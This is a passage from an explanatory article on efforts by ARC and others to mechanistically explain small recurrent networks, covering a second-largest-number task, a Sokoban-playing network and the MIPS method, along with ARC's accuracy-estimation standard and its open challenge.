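In the last row, unit 7 holds 5 − 1. Unit 6 leaves out the 3, which doesn't change the maximum. Unit 1 leaves out the 5, so the maximum falls to 3 and the unit holds 3 − 1. Such units are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

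Ablating one of these units would give a confusing result. If unit 4 is held at zero, unit 2 also stays at zero, and with the inputs above, all five units do. The damage would show that unit 4 is important but not that it records increases, and it would combine the loss of five different quantities.

### Why ARC stopped there

ARC used the same idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten maxima that each leave out one number. It has 22 units and is 99 per cent accurate. The researchers give three reasons why they could not get much further with the trained network.

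They relied on five units with few strong connections, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected. They did not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one, so the hand-built network might solve the task differently. They also rounded the weights without tracking the resulting errors, which are more serious for units that depend on many others.

The hand-built network also shows that an apparently good explanation can give a poor estimate. Using its 99 per cent accuracy as an estimate for the trained network would give an error of 3.7 points, which is the typical error from sampling only 33 sequences. Describing the hand-built network's better algorithm does not fully explain the trained network, because it does not account for the trained network's mistakes.

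ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine this analysis of units with the symmetry methods that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis. It has made finding such an estimate a public challenge, in which a method has to match random sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. The noise rules out a method that always returns 95.3 per cent, which would otherwise succeed.

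### What readers found

Two readers posted analyses of the 432-weight network in the comments on ARC's announcement. They are informal, and nobody appears to have replicated them.

One reader of ARC's post studied the inputs that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive through the recurrent weights. The reader approximated these inputs as a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest, with the second-largest replaced by zero if it was negative. The multiples depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the inputs (R² = 0.992), although the figure fell to about 95 per cent for some subsets.

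ARC's derivation already implies a formula of this kind for units 1, 6 and 7. A maximum that leaves out one number equals the second-largest number if the omitted number was the largest, and otherwise equals the largest, so its value depends on when the largest number arrived. The agreement supports both analyses, and the fit also covers unit 8. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, had not examined ten of the other units, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it has to output.

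The other reader, Martin Keane, began with ablation and found that almost every removal greatly lowered accuracy. He made more progress by simplifying the inputs. When he set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent and some oscillating groups of units became easier to see. When he kept only the largest number, he could watch the network respond to a single input over time. He sorted the units into comparators, "wave" units, "bridge" units and a few special cases, and found that unit 7 compares inputs with the running maximum, as ARC's formula implies.

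Keane then describes the whole hidden state as moving along a spiral, with the readout converting the state's angle into a position in the sequence. The network also has to distinguish whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. According to Keane, it does this with an offset about a quarter of the size of the main spiral, which raises the score for the second-largest number's position and lowers the score for the largest's.

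He later found that the set of active units becomes quite stable after a large input. Once the active units are known, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. This matrix is different for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. Three dimensions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one dimension accounts for 87 to 93 per cent when the second-largest comes first.

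Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thought Keane was getting close and asked whether Keane could turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate. That would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with further analysis but was not sure it was what Hilton had asked for.

His simplified inputs may be part of the difficulty. The network is always right when the eight smaller numbers are zero, so its 4.7 per cent error rate must come from the effects of those numbers. The simplification removes these errors, but an estimate of the network's accuracy has to predict them.

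### What it means that every unit matters

Keane's ablations rule out some explanations. If nearly every unit is necessary, an account of only five of the 16 is incomplete, even if it is accurate about those five. The ablations also show that the network has little redundancy of the kind that hid the short-range number units in the English LSTM.

Keane found that two or three dimensions are enough to describe most of the readout for a given pair of positions, even though almost every unit matters. These results therefore do not show that the network's computation is complicated. The hundred units that shared one signal were similar, but removing any one of them had only a tiny effect. Removing a unit from this network has a large effect, probably because the network is small and each unit's value feeds into later steps, as with unit 4.

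Ablation was uninformative because accuracy was almost the same whichever single part was removed. Simplifying the inputs worked better because it left the network intact and reduced what it had to compute. Plots of the hidden state then showed a regular path that was not apparent from the ablation results. Visualisation therefore helped, but it has not yet led to an explanation that meets ARC's standard.

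ARC gives a more general reason why studying one unit at a time fails. A mechanistic estimate needs parts that are simple and independent of one another, so that their effects can be combined without missing anything. A single unit is simple enough, since it only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU. But its value is correlated with the values of other units, and the network's behaviour depends on those correlations.

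### Two more successful cases

In 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network with more than a million weights that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's hidden state contains grids of units that match the layout of the puzzle. In some of these grids, a high value on a square represents a plan to push a box from that square in a particular direction.

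The recurrent weights extend these plans from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the values in the relevant grids and checking whether the network's moves changed as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a knockout that only makes the network play worse.

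The Sokoban network has about 3,000 times as many weights as the one ARC could not fully explain, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to explain. Its structure makes it easier to explain, because the same small set of weights applies at every square and the plans have a visible layout. The researchers also claimed only a partial explanation, whereas ARC would ask for something closer to deducing what share of puzzles the network solves.

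MIPS, a method that Eric Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, automatically turns small recurrent networks into computer programs. It trains a network on a task, simplifies the weights, and tries to represent the hidden states as whole numbers or bits. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce how these values change from step to step, and writes the result as Python code. This worked for 32 of 62 tasks.

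A program of this kind is an explanation that anyone can run and check. The approach suits tasks in which the network needs to remember only a few distinct values. A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, for example, has to carry only a 0 or a 1 to the next step. The hidden states then fall into two clusters, and a table with a few rows describes everything the network does. The second-largest task has no such table, because the network has to store and compare real numbers. The other 30 tasks show that a network can learn even a simple algorithm in a form that this method cannot convert.

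### Whether the standard is too strict

Many people who want a network explained do not need to deduce its accuracy from its weights. A linguist may want to know where an LSTM stores grammatical number, and an engineer may want to change one behaviour without affecting others. Finding the two number units in the English LSTM answered the linguist's question, although nobody has derived that network's accuracy this way. Anyone who wants only the accuracy can measure it on a few thousand examples.

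ARC's standard is too strict for some purposes. It is also irrelevant to others, because an explanation could meet it without helping a person understand anything. ARC says it is not looking for human understanding. It expects that a full explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible, and that an algorithm would read it. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

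ARC demands so much because it wants to estimate the probability of very rare failures, and a plausible account of how the network usually works is not enough for that. ARC gives the example of a failure that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10^−18, so finding a single case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million runs.

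A numerical standard also helps check partial explanations. The five-unit analysis of the 432-weight network is precise and almost certainly right about those units, so a reader could easily assume it explains most of the network's behaviour. Trying to estimate the network's accuracy from the analysis makes it obvious how much is missing. One weakness of this standard is that an "explanation" could simply contain the right number. ARC deals with this by requiring that the same explanation can be used to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network as accurately as sampling would.

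### Progress on the challenge

Nobody appears to have met ARC's challenge so far. In an undated comment, Hilton wrote that he knew of no specific effort on the networks in the previous six months apart from the readers' comments, which he said had made "fairly marginal" progress. In his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling as a target that can be surprisingly difficult to reach, even for networks with dozens to hundreds of weights.

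ARC has had more success with feedforward networks with random weights. It reports an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's means, variances and higher-order statistics from those of the layer before. Hilton says that ARC's existing algorithms work poorly on deep networks, and a prize contest that ARC launched in 2026 raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32 to encourage better algorithms.

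This work is relevant to recurrent networks because their time steps act like layers. However, training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and the estimator would have to account for it. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's new executive director, puts the chance that finding such explanations will be tractable below 50%.
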